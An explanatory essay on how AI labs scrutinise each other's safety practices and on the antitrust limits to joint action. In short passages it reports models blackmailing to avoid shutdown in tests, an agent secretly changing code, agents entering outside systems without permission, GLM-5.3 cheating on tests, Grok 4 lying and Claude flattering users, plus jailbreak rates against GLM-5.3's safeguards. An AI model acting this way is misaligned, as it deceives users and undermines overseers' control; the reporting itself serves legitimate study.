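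Anthropic tested for misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any model and rated OpenAI's o3 the most robust, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. Claude was more cautious but often flattered users, sometimes to the point of confirming their delusions, according to Briefly's summary of the same findings, *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Anthropic's top rating for its main competitor's model suggests that it wasn't using the tests as advertising.

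OpenAI and Anthropic each used tests that they already ran on their own models, so neither invented a standard to embarrass the other. But they didn't agree on a pass mark, and it is hard to show that the exercise changed anything. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's criticisms generally matched work it was already doing, and pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had launched before the results came out.

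The labs called the exercise a pilot, and they do not appear to have held a second round of mutual testing. Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general use of Claude by the time the labs published. OpenAI found the tests easy to run and said that shared software and standards would make another round easier. It suggested that government testing institutes could help with that.

### Tests without an invitation

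Labs have continued to test rivals' models unilaterally. Researchers on an Anthropic fellowship programme worked with Thinking Machines to write more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model must choose between two principles. Anthropic reported that its own models and those from OpenAI, Google and xAI often made very different choices, and that choices differed even among models from the same company. The researchers used these differences to find gaps and contradictions in the written rules that labs train their models to follow.

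Anthropic's best-known tests of this kind, from 2025, put models from across the industry in scenarios where they could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Claude was among the models that misbehaved. In a 2026 update, Anthropic described four more failures in simulated work. In one, an AI agent secretly changed code, and in another, an agent helped a user commit fraud. Anthropic stresses that none of this happened in real use. The scenarios show what models can be pushed to do, but they are a poor guide to how often models would do it.

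These tests meet the second of the three conditions well, since Anthropic treats its own model the same way as other labs' models. Anthropic has also let outsiders check some of its claims. For its *2025 pilot risk report*, it asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the company's account of its risks. METR could read the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic asked it to comment on whether the removals were appropriate. However, Anthropic picked the reviewer, and no rival had a say.

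### Grok 4 and the missing safety report

xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, a day after an earlier version of its chatbot had posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". It published no system card for the new model. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that xAI had handled safety in a "completely irresponsible" way. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but the public could not see the results.

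Barak and Marks were holding xAI to a practice that its competitors had adopted and to the spirit of a commitment it had signed. In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish safety reports on important new models. xAI was just starting up and made no such promise. It did sign the commitments that governments and AI companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which called for each company to publish a safety policy and be open about how it applied that policy. xAI issued a draft policy in February 2025 and then missed its own deadline for the final one.

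xAI's competitors had not always followed the custom of publishing a safety report with each new model either. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Marks admitted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also had problems, but argued that they at least did some testing and documented it. Both critics posted as individuals, and their employers did not sanction xAI.

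xAI published a model card for Grok 4 on August 20, six weeks after the launch, and finished its safety policy the same day. It then published cards for Grok 4 Fast in September and Grok 4.1 in November at about the time it released them. This is the clearest change of conduct to follow any of these criticisms. The criticism may not have caused it, because xAI had meanwhile signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks for similar documents.

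Publishing a report is also easier than making a model safer. xAI's new policy set a limit on dishonesty: a model should lie in fewer than half of the cases on a test called MASK. Grok 4 lied in 43% of them. Because xAI published both numbers, outsiders could see that the model passed and how undemanding the limit was.

### Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back its parameters for two weeks of further safety work. By the company's own figures, the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. It was well behind Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% against 78.0%, according to eWeek. Z.ai then released the parameters under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

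Anthropic published its warning, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on September 29. The researchers reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but never worked on Claude with its safeguards in place. They concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they added that defenders could use the model too.

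Anthropic's claim that the model's skills were close to Mythos's is believable if the comparison is with the right Mythos. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference that chance could easily produce. But Mythos Preview dates from the spring, and Z.ai's own scores show Mythos 5 far ahead at the same kind of task. A delay of about four months is also within the range that government testers reported in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

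Like Anthropic, other testers found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. Fasano and colleagues cite an assessment published twelve days earlier, in which CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Irregular, a security company that has also tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, later got it to complete some multi-stage attacks. In separate tests the model broke its instructions, which Pogorelec (2026) reported under the headline *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. A model that cheats may score higher than its skill warrants, so testers need to check how it reached an answer before they count it.

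Anthropic's figures on safeguards have less outside support. CAISI ran hijacking tests on GLM-5.2, the previous model, but these don't establish whether Anthropic's figures are right. CAISI planted instructions in material that the model reads, whereas Anthropic tested whether the user could talk the model into an attack, and a model can be good at resisting one but bad at resisting the other.

#### The harm so far

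By October 6, more than a month after Z.ai released the parameters of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, an open-model developer, argued that this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of a known attack is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a year without one would be much stronger evidence. Criminals don't disclose which model they used, investigators often need months to work out what happened, and an attacker might use the model for only one step.

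#### The rule that Z.ai is supposed to have broken

Anthropic's complaint implies a rule that nobody should release a model this good at hacking unless its safeguards work. Anthropic followed a version of this rule itself by giving Mythos Preview only to selected defenders at first, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

For an open-weight developer, though, the rule effectively bans releasing any model above a certain skill level, because users can train the refusals away. It has little effect on Anthropic, which keeps Claude's parameters private. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public while Z.ai gave away a competing product. Anthropic may still be right about the risk, but a rule that would burden only the critic's competitors needs better evidence than one that would also burden the critic.

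OpenAI has shown how a developer of open models could meet a less absolute rule. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and checked that they remained less capable than o3. Z.ai could publish results from the same kind of test. Under its earlier name, Zhipu, Z.ai also signed the Seoul commitments alongside xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, promising to say which risks it would consider intolerable and not to release a model that went beyond them. A rival could reasonably ask Z.ai where it had set that limit for hacking and how close GLM-5.3 came.

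Anthropic's warning came too late to change this release. On August 17, after Z.ai had announced the model but before it released the parameters, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai released the parameters anyway. It had chosen its two-week delay before Brockman's warning, so neither American lab caused the delay.

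### Criticism in other directions

Clear cases of a Chinese lab attacking an American lab's safety practice are hard to find. DeepSeek came closest when it published its R1 research in *Nature* in September 2025 and included safety scores for American models. It rated R1, without added filters, as moderately safe and about level with GPT-4o, but did not accuse the American labs of poor safety practice.

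Access may be part of the reason. Anthropic needed no permission to attack GLM-5.3 because anyone can download it, but Z.ai has no permitted way to try the same attacks on Claude because Anthropic doesn't sell to companies with Chinese owners. Anthropic has security reasons for that rule, but the rule also prevents the companies Anthropic criticises most from checking its claim that the attacks fail on Claude.

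American rivals criticise each other more freely, and sometimes without applying any standard. In January 2026 Elon Musk told people on X not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT, replying to a post that linked the chatbot to several deaths. Sam Altman replied that Musk had at other times complained that ChatGPT was too restrictive, and he brought up fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. Both men were talking about real harms, but neither proposed a test that both ChatGPT and Grok would have to pass, so neither company had anything definite to fix.

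OpenAI's safety policy of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the other developer. Even with those conditions, a lab's public criticism of a rival under such a policy could both put pressure on the rival and help the lab justify relaxing its own requirements.

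### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes technical guidance, supports research and gives its members a private way to warn each other. Under an agreement announced in March 2025, members share information about exploitable flaws in models or safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and new abilities that might endanger the public.

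A member that discovers a jailbreak can therefore tell its competitors before criminals try it on them. OpenAI did something similar when it told the Forum about the trick that exposed its models' hidden reasoning. Such sharing helps even if members distrust each other, because each would rather learn about a flaw from a competitor than from an attack. It works less well for mistakes, because a lab that tells its rivals about a failed safety test gives them something to use against it, so it may prefer to say nothing.

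The Forum does little to discipline its members. Its founders said that members should show a strong commitment to safety, so in principle they could refuse or drop a company that didn't. But the Forum has announced no penalty for a member that releases a model carelessly or keeps a known flaw to itself, and competition law limits how rivals can jointly punish a company. Excluding a careless company would also hurt everyone else, because it would stop sending warnings as well as receiving them. Chinese labs already do neither.

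### The White House Accord

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, the same day Anthropic published its warning about GLM-5.3. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Forum, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese lab.

The accord runs to a page of text. Its terms, as set out by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, are that each company training or deploying frontier models should have:

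- controls on what its models can do during training and use, covering hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems by accident
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them

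The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it says that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, the president's adviser, treated it more as finished work.

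The accord helps labs hold each other to account mainly because both the critics and the labs they criticise have signed it. xAI can no longer answer a complaint about missing controls by saying that it never accepted the standard. The other signatories must meet the same standard, and the clause on accidental hacking is relevant to the conduct of three of them. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

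But the auditors in this arrangement work for the company they audit. If an outside auditor finds that Meta can't reliably contain its models, the report goes to a committee of Meta's board, and the published terms don't entitle OpenAI or Anthropic to see it. The companies could fix this by agreeing to exchange redacted audit summaries at their regular meetings and to say which problems remain open. A signatory would then know when another had fallen behind, and could at least ask about it before a new release.

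The quality of the audits is another open question. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor still depends heavily on what the company chooses to provide. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that. As a near-term goal for the leading labs, they recommend the second level, where the auditor sees more private information and examines the whole company. The term "independent auditor" could apply at any level, so a company could honour the accord with an audit at the lowest.

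A standard is even harder to enforce when outsiders can't read it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others went over a separate voluntary framework for vetting new models, and that the White House said it had no plans to publish it. There may be security reasons for hiding some of the tests, but a researcher at a university or at a lab outside the group can't say that a release broke rules only the participants have seen.

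### Why audits might not slow a race

Even good audits would not address the speed at which labs are competing, which is one of Amodei's worries. The economist Gan (2026) modelled this competition in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and applied the model to the accord. Labs in the model gain by reaching very powerful AI first, but they all lose everything if any one of them causes a catastrophe.

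The central comparison is between what a month's delay costs and what it saves. Let $h$ be the amount by which one more month would reduce the total danger, $r$ the cost of simply getting the reward a month later, $c$ the cost to one lab of falling behind its rivals, and $N$ the number of labs. If the labs moved together, nobody would fall behind, and they would accept the delay whenever

$$h > r.$$

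A lab on its own counts only its own share of the damage, one part in $N$, and it also worries about losing the race. It accepts the delay only if

$$\frac{h}{N} > r + c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad h > N(r + c).$$

With Gan's figures of three labs and a monthly $r$ of 0.25%, labs acting together would wait whenever the benefit of waiting exceeded 0.25%. If each lab ignores the damage to others, the threshold rises to 0.75%. Fear of losing raises it to about 8.3%, so most of the hurry comes from competition. Three racing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

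Gan finds that the accord wouldn't slow the race because it changes none of the terms in the second inequality. Its audits could still reduce the danger by making labs devote more resources to safety. If every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to about 54%. A common speed limit would lower it to about 4%.

Those percentages rest on assumptions and aren't forecasts. The 75% is an assumption from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the labs race at an assumed speed. The comparison between policies is more informative than the levels, though it also shifts with the assumptions. The accord might also help in a way the model leaves out, because a board committee that read a bad audit could hold back a release. If that happened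 often, and to all the signatories, audits would roughly limit how fast the labs could race.

### Whether contracts deter outside tests

Labs can agree to loosen the rules for each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Independent researchers usually work under the standard contracts, which make no such allowance. If a university team used a paid account to repeat OpenAI's jailbreaking test on GPT, with roughly 1,200 attempts to get round the safeguards, it could lose the account and any other project that relied on it.

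In March 2024, several hundred researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to suspend or sue people who test models in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Brundage and colleagues were still recommending one in January 2026. Their proposal would protect only people who follow established good practice, partly because someone collecting a model's outputs to train another model could otherwise call the work a safety study.

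It is hard to know how much research the contracts have prevented, because studies that researchers didn't dare to run leave no record. Plenty of adversarial testing goes ahead anyway, and labs seem to tolerate much of it. But tolerating it gives a lab some influence over what the public hears. Brundage and colleagues note that when companies grant outsiders deeper access, they do so under private contracts and can substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of the results.

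Even a little influence over when outside testers publish could let a lab distort the public record. Suppose ten teams test a model and four find a serious problem. If the lab persuades two of those four to wait until it has fixed the fault, readers see eight studies, two of which report a problem, so the rate appears to be 25% instead of 40%. Each delay might be reasonable, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The lab could avoid misleading readers by listing every outside test it had agreed to, including those whose results weren't yet public.

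The contracts may also push researchers towards models that they can test without the developer's permission. Within about two months of the release of GLM-5.3's parameters, CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular had all published findings about it, and they did not need accounts that Z.ai could close. This scrutiny is good for users of open-weight models, but it also makes those models' faults easier to find. A closed model might have few published failures because it is safer, or because fewer outsiders were allowed to look for them.

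## What competition law lets rivals enforce

Anthropic broke no obvious American law when it decided on its own to cut most of Windsurf's access to Claude. If it had first agreed with OpenAI and Google that none of them would supply Windsurf, Windsurf could have sued all three for triple its losses. American competition (antitrust) law is much stricter about a refusal to sell when competitors agree on it, so a lab is fairly free to punish a rival on its own but takes a serious legal risk if it organises the punishment with other labs.

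### A seller acting alone

In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court said that a private company may generally choose its customers, as long as it isn't trying to create or keep a monopoly. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, covers that exception. To win under it, Windsurf would have had to prove that Anthropic had monopoly power (the power to raise prices or exclude competitors across a whole market) and that it got or kept this power by shutting others out instead of selling a better product. American courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half the market, and they usually look for a much larger share. Windsurf could buy from OpenAI and Google, so its claim would probably have failed for lack of monopoly power.

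Even a monopolist seldom has to supply a competitor. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains stopped offering a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth. It refused to sell tickets to its rival even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against it because giving up profitable sales suggested that it wanted to hurt the smaller company. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court placed that case near the limit of what the law forbids. Anthropic also gave up profitable sales when it cut off OpenAI, but the exception doesn't apply to a company without monopoly power.

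A seller takes a bigger risk if it uses supply to control whom its customers deal with. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), the only daily newspaper in an Ohio town refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station, and the Court ruled that the newspaper had attempted to monopolise. A dominant lab's conduct would look much like the newspaper's if it supplied Cursor only on the condition that Cursor drop Grok.

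### Competitors acting together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, even if none of the companies involved is a monopolist. One such agreement is a group boycott, in which competitors agree not to deal with a particular firm. The plaintiff must prove the agreement. It isn't enough to show that several labs cut off the same company in the same week, because each may have reacted independently to the same news.

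Courts condemn some boycotts without considering whether they did any good. Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), they have mostly reserved this rule for groups that have market power or control something a competitor needs. Otherwise they apply the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The defendants can then show that it also helped competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

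Safety is hard to use as a defence under either approach. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and only Congress can decide otherwise. Labs therefore couldn't defend a joint rule by arguing that competition in AI is too dangerous, as some of their leaders believe, but they could still argue that the rule makes the market work better, for example by giving buyers reliable information about risk.

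### The dress makers' boycott

*Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) is the closest precedent for a joint campaign against copying. The Guild's members designed and made expensive women's clothes. Other manufacturers copied the designs and sold the copies for less, which the Guild called "style piracy". Neither copyright nor patents protected the designs, so the copying was generally legal.

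The Guild's members agreed not to sell to any retailer that stocked copies, and more than 12,000 retailers signed promises to cooperate, many of them under pressure. The Guild sent inspectors into shops and ran its own tribunals, with a right of appeal, to decide whether a dress was a copy. It put uncooperative shops on a list of red cards, audited its members, and fined those who sold to a shop on the list. In 1936 the members made more than 60% of the women's garments that sold wholesale for $10.75 or more, so a good dress shop could hardly do without them.

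The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, ordered the Guild to stop, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order. The boycott limited where shops could buy and where makers could sell, and its purpose was to suppress competition from copies. The Court also objected that the Guild had become "an extra-governmental agency" with its own laws, courts and penalties. The Guild wanted to prove that piracy did damage, but the Court held that this evidence was irrelevant, because the victims could not have organised a boycott to stop copying even if it had been unlawful in every state.

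Strong evidence of distillation therefore does not justify a boycott. Even if Anthropic proved every claim in its February report, it would have no right to agree with OpenAI and Google on a joint punishment. It would have to punish the distiller without coordinating with its rivals, sue it, or persuade the government to act.

### Shared lists of suspected distillers

Suppose four labs keep a shared list of companies they suspect of distillation, and each promises to close the account of any company on it. This is close to the Guild's red cards. The labs together supply most of the best closed models, they decide who is guilty, and some of the companies they cut off are competitors. A court might condemn the arrangement automatically, and the labs would struggle to defend it even under the rule of reason.

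The analogy fails in some respects. The Guild punished shops in order to hurt the copyists, whereas the labs would refuse to deal with the suspected copyists themselves. A closer equivalent would be an agreement not to supply Airbnb while it used Alibaba's Qwen. The Guild's targets had also bought and copied dresses openly, while the accused Chinese labs allegedly used false names. If each lab already refuses Chinese customers under its own policy, a joint refusal takes little away from them, so it may do little extra harm to competition.

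The deception matters most if the labs share information without agreeing how to respond. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers had offered builders fixed prices for particular jobs. Some builders claimed more cement than the job needed, which let them keep the low price if the market price rose. The makers investigated the jobs and told each other what they found. The Supreme Court allowed this because it helped sellers prevent fraud and left each free to act on the information or ignore it. Warnings about accounts with false identities resemble this case more closely than the Guild's.

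The safest system would share only technical signs and let each lab search its own records and reach its own conclusion. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) lists some signs that a Washington think tank has proposed, including network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, which let labs recognise matching text without showing it to each other. Sharing company names is riskier, because the recipients may close the accounts without investigating, and recommending a penalty is riskier still. Labs should also keep prices, sales figures and release plans out of these exchanges, because competitors could use them to coordinate in other ways.

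Automatic sharing would also make false accusations far more damaging. Let $f$ be the chance that one lab wrongly flags an innocent customer, and $N$ the number of labs from which that customer buys. If the labs judge separately and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that the customer loses all of them is $f^N$. If one flag is enough for every lab to close the account, it is

$$1-(1-f)^N \approx Nf.$$

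If four labs each have a false alarm rate of 0.1% and make their decisions independently, an innocent customer has a one in a trillion chance of losing access to all four. If each lab also bans anyone the others ban, the chance rises to about 0.4%, or about 1,200 of 300,000 innocent customers. The real difference would be smaller, because a company whose tests look suspicious to Anthropic will probably look suspicious to OpenAI too. But a wrongly accused company that could usually survive losing one supplier may not survive losing all of them.

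### Notice and a hearing

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court considered what a self-policing industry owes the people it punishes. Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, relied on private telephone lines to the Exchange's member firms. In 1959 the Exchange ordered those firms to cut the lines. It gave Silver no warning or hearing and would not explain the decision when asked.

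The Court said that this would normally have been an unlawful boycott. The Exchange's one possible excuse was a 1934 federal law that required it to police its members. The Court accepted that this duty could justify some collective refusals, but not one imposed without notice, reasons or a chance to reply. A hearing might have shown that the Exchange had made a mistake, or that its members wanted to get rid of a competitor. Having to state reasons would also make an industry body less likely to act on bad ones.

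By that standard, a joint system would have to give an accused company details of the flagged requests and more time than the 24 hours that one anonymous customer said Anthropic allowed. The decision would also have to come from someone who doesn't compete with the company.

But under *Silver*, holding hearings wouldn't by itself make a boycott by labs lawful. No statute tells labs to police each other the way the 1934 act told the Exchange to police its members. The Guild had trials and appeals, and the Supreme Court counted them against it. *Silver* also doesn't help a customer that a single lab has cut off without a hearing, because the Court held in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* that poor procedure doesn't make an otherwise lawful refusal unlawful.

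### How European law differs

The European Union's treaty draws the same line, in Article 102 for dominant companies and Article 101 for agreements, but the tests differ.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by one company | The company needs monopoly power, and a duty to supply a rival is rare | The company needs a dominant position, which courts presume at a market share of about 50% and sometimes find below it |
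| Refusal by agreement | Automatically unlawful for some powerful groups; otherwise the rule of reason | Unlawful if its object or effect is to restrict competition, unless it meets four conditions |
| Main penalties | Triple damages in private suits, court orders, and prison for the worst cartels | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and emergency orders during an investigation |

In *Bronner* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice limited a dominant company's duty to supply to cases where refusing threatens to eliminate a competitor, the competitor has no real substitute, and the company has no good reason to refuse. The court relaxed this test in February 2025, in a case about Google's refusal to let an Italian charging app work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. It held that when a company has built a platform for outsiders to use, an app maker need not show that it couldn't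 survive without access. An API is also built for outsiders, so a lab with a dominant model might have less freedom to close accounts in Europe than in the United States, though no lab clearly has a dominant model yet.

Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and preserves real competition. This gives labs a clearer way to present the benefits of a joint safety rule than American law does, but they would have to prove that the rule meets all four conditions. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the Court of Justice largely accepted banks sharing records of borrowers who had defaulted, provided that there were many banks and each decided for itself whether to lend. The market for leading AI models has few sellers, so a shared list of distillers would face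 closer scrutiny.

The European Commission has also punished competitors for agreeing to hold back technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do it. The case shows that competitors can break the law by agreeing to develop something more slowly, though a joint pause in AI might make models safer, whereas the carmakers' agreement made cars dirtier.

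### Meta and WhatsApp

A regulator has already intervened when a company cut off rival AI products. Meta owns WhatsApp and includes its own assistant, Meta AI, in the app. OpenAI and Microsoft also offered chatbots there, through an interface that WhatsApp provides to businesses. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms to exclude companies whose main product on WhatsApp was a general-purpose AI assistant, such as ChatGPT. An airline could still use AI to answer its passengers' questions. The ban applied to existing chatbots from January 15, 2026.

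Meta said the chatbots strained a system it had designed for businesses to talk to their customers, and that people could find AI assistants in app stores and on the web. Both points may be true, but the new terms removed Meta AI's rivals from an app with billions of users and left Meta AI in place.

Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it finished the case, because rivals might suffer damage that a later ruling couldn't repair. The European Commission opened its own investigation that month, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 it told Meta it intended to issue a similar emergency order. Meta exempted Italian users, and in March it offered to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp across Europe for a year if they paid a fee.

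WhatsApp is harder to replace than Claude. A programmer who loses Claude can use GPT the same afternoon, but a chatbot company that loses WhatsApp can't move its users' friends to another app. The Italian order therefore doesn't suggest that Anthropic had to keep supplying OpenAI, but it does show that a regulator can restore access within months, much faster than most lawsuits could. Charging for that access can undo much of the benefit, because a small company may be unable to pay Meta's fee, while Meta AI pays nothing.

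### The subscribers' suit

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed an antitrust suit over the proposed slowdown against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, that they want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

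The subscribers allege that the companies agreed to slow down together, and that customers would get less for their money as a result. They object to what the complaint calls the "shortcut" of replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They do not object to a lab slowing down by itself, or to labs asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also warned that AI could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements.

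The subscribers must first prove that the labs agreed. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), showing that competitors acted alike isn't enough. The evidence is uneven across the four companies. Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators access to its systems, while Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay without promising anything similar (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been in touch with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The subscribers' lawyers will want to know what the three companies discussed, though talks about safety are not an agreement to slow down.

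The complaint also cites the July statement in which employees of several labs described the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The statement is weaker evidence because it asked the government to act, and the Supreme Court generally protects competitors who lobby together. OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models later in September, but it had its own reasons, since it had disclosed that its agents had got into outside systems.

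If the subscribers prove an agreement, they will argue that it limited output, like a deal among farmers to plant less wheat, and that the court should condemn it automatically. The labs could reply that careful testing makes a better product, though *Professional Engineers* stops them from arguing that racing is too dangerous. The subscribers would also have to show what they lost, which is difficult when the better model never existed. The damages could still be large. If ten million people paid $20 a month and the slowdown made the service worth 5% less, the damages would be $10 million a month, which the law would triple to $30 million.

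None of the four companies had answered the Associated Press by the day after the filing. Before the suit, Altman had said that OpenAI did not think it had to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin. On October 1 the case was still a proposed class action, and a judge had yet to decide whether the four plaintiffs could sue on behalf of everyone else. On September 29, the labs' leaders had signed the White House accord and agreed to meet regularly to set standards. President Trump's support doesn't make those meetings immune from antitrust law. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't excuse price fixing by pointing to encouragement from government officials.

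### Proposals for an exemption

In the September essay Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A bill to do that already existed. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on July 23, and members of both parties had introduced it in the House. The bill would protect companies that:

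- share information or assistance about listed AI security risks, including distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that seriously threatens national security
- agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI in order to reduce those risks, if they notify the Justice Department in writing first

The listed risks also include help with biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer control. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for no other substantial purpose. The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement that would probably make the risks worse.

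An article in Just Security makes the fullest case for the bill. Its authors work with an institute that advised the bill's sponsors. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. The agencies made this worse in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. A lab can ask them to review a plan in advance, but an answer often takes months. Some measures also work only if every lab adopts them. If Anthropic restricts a new model to trusted partners but OpenAI sells an equally good one to everyone, a distiller will use OpenAI's.

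In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC declared that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Private plaintiffs could still sue, so Congress wrote the protection into law in 2015. The new bill follows that law but goes much further by allowing companies to agree to delay a product. Unlike a warning about hackers, a delay takes something away from customers.

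The bill says that its protection for sharing information does not permit "boycotting", but it puts no such limit on its protection for agreements to restrict AI. Labs might argue that a joint refusal to serve a company suspected of distillation is an agreement to limit the "use" of AI. They would have to notify the Justice Department, which would keep the notice secret, and the bill gives the accused company no right to reply. Congress could close this gap by extending the ban on boycotts to both protections, or by requiring labs to give the accused company the notice and reasons that the Court wanted in *Silver*.

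Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026), in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, listed Google among the bill's supporters, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. AIP's page tracking the Senate version, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, shows no action after the bill's introduction. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption at one stage of the negotiations over this year's defence bill.

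#### The objections

Many critics don't trust the companies. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collude. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for safety rules while they also sought permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later called the labs' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", meaning that the exemption would protect them from new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

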